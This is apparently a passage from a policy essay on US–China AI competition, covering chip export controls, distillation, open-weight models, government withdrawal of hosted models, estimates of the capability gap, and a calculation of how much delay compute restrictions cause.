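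The reviewer agrees with Manchi and Kotasthane about RISC-V but thinks they overrate the importance of open-source hardware in geopolitics. He argues that open hardware is where open-source software was twenty years ago, and that chip companies guard their designs more closely than programmers guard code. He expects it will be some time before an open design matches the best commercial chips. AI chips give another reason for doubt. Huawei can already design a chip that runs a strong model, but its main difficulty is getting enough of them made, and a free instruction set won't improve SMIC's yield.

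### Ideas, outputs and weights

The fourth premise is the weakest because methods, model outputs, and the models themselves can all spread without any chip crossing a border.

Methods spread through papers. DeepSeek relies on techniques such as the mixture-of-experts design, which saves compute by activating only part of a model for each query. It published its techniques, American university researchers reproduced some of the results, and American companies began adapting the methods. Export controls on chips do not stop this exchange, which benefits both sides.

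AI capabilities can spread through distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. A strong model's record of a long programming task can show how it found a bug, tested a fix and recovered from mistakes. A developer who trains on many such records gets some of the benefit of the compute that produced the stronger model. According to the Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), Anthropic said in February 2026 that groups linked to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic reported a larger campaign in September.

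These are Anthropic's own attributions, and nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation improved the Chinese models. There is some indirect evidence of distillation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot's Kimi K3 significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the newest frontier models, and The Decoder took this as some support for the distillation allegations. A plausible explanation for the weakness is that American safeguards block many of the outputs a copier would need for hacking, though Kimi K3 could also simply be worse at cyber tasks.

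Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the most difference outside China. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable one at the time. Someone in a third country can now use a model close to the frontier without paying to train one. They can also remove its safeguards, although GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to develop software exploits. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Controls on chips for China affect this kind of spread only by delaying the Chinese developers who release the models.

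The US government has started to control models as well. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Kumar and Sahu describe a directive that suspended access for foreign users worldwide overnight. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concludes that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although a June executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

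A government can cut off a hosted model far faster than a supply of chips. Anthropic can shut off access to the models it hosts, while a chip in Malaysia keeps working whatever Washington decides. Withdrawing a model also stops anyone from distilling it. But it hurts customers in friendly countries as well as rivals, and it has no effect on weights that people have already downloaded. Kotasthane and Manchi's warning about bystanders who fear being next seems to apply more strongly here, since an Indian company can lose a hosted model in a day.

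### How far behind Chinese models are

Most recent estimates put the gap between American and Chinese models at four to eight months:

- Epoch AI finds an average of seven months since 2023, with a range from four to 14.
- CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026.
- CAISI found GLM-5.2, from June 2026, similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which implies about six months.
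- The UK's AI Security Institute puts leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV.

Percentages make the gap look smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reports a 2.7 percent difference, taken from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave around 3 percent in October. Such figures depend heavily on the tests, because strong models score close together near the top of easy or familiar ones. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 percent on one mathematics contest against GPT-5.5's 100, but 46 percent against 79 on ARC-AGI-2 and 44 against 78 on an unpublished software test.

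The newest figures suggest a wider gap. In early December 2026, 祁 reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth with 47. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) had ranked Kimi K3 third with 57, but the company added harder and less public tests to its index in October, so the two results do not measure a decline. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, while 祁's figures put it 15 to 18 behind. The EconoTimes article also reports that, on another index, Kimi took only 93 days to match an American closed model.

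None of these measures isolates the effect of export controls, since American companies also have far more money. Kumar and Sahu infer from the narrowing of the gap up to March 2026 that a lead in hardware was not producing a lead in models. Distillation and smuggled chips may equally have offset part of the hardware lead. A steady lag of several months is a reasonable result if the aim is outpacing, which means staying ahead without cutting a rival off, but a poor one if the aim is denial, because China still gets each capability within a year.

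### How much delay less compute causes

A simple calculation shows what cutting a rival's compute can achieve. As an illustration, suppose that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given capability to a third each year, in line with an Epoch AI estimate that CSIS cites. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can match a fixed capability after t years, where

3ᵗ = 10, so t = ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

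Even a very successful crackdown that removed half of a rival's chips would delay the rival by about 0.6 years (ln 2 / ln 3), or less than eight months.

Efficiency gains let a follower recreate old capabilities with less compute, but as RAND explains, they also let companies with more chips train stronger models. The leader keeps buying chips, too. CSIS cites growth in compute of 4.6 times a year, or 13.8 times once better algorithms are included. If the follower's compute grows as fast but stays at a tenth of the leader's, it reaches each new level ln 10 / ln 13.8 ≈ 0.9 years later. If its compute doesn't grow and only its algorithms improve, it needs about 2.4 years to repeat each year of the leader's progress. Keeping a rival from adding chips each year therefore matters much more than a single cut, so SMIC's future yields are more important than the number of chips China has today.

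The calculation also assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate for everyone. RAND argues that finding better algorithms itself takes compute, because researchers have to run many experiments to find the few ideas that work. If so, a follower short of chips would improve more slowly. If its efficiency only doubled each year, the original 2.1 years would become 3.3. Published methods and distillation reduce this effect because they let the follower skip some of the experiments.

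Using AI for AI research could increase the leader's advantage. 祁 reports an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mainly because the company uses AI in its own research. Followers don't benefit from efficiency gains that a company finds this way and keeps to itself.

The value of a delay depends on how soon very powerful AI arrives and how the time is used. If such AI is two years away, an eight-month delay is a third of the remaining time and could decide which country has it first. If it is fifteen years away, China has time to solve its manufacturing problems. A government could use the delay to test models and repair software that those models might attack. If American companies simply race ahead, the delay gives the United States an advantage without making anyone's AI safer.

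tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask instead what the gap would be if American companies slowed down to do safety work. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that China produces with its own compute, talent and data, and those it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other means. If most are homegrown, Chinese developers would keep advancing and an American slowdown could last little longer than the current lead. If most derive from American models, the slowdown would hold China back too. They single out distillation because its effect is plausibly large and American companies can do something about it.
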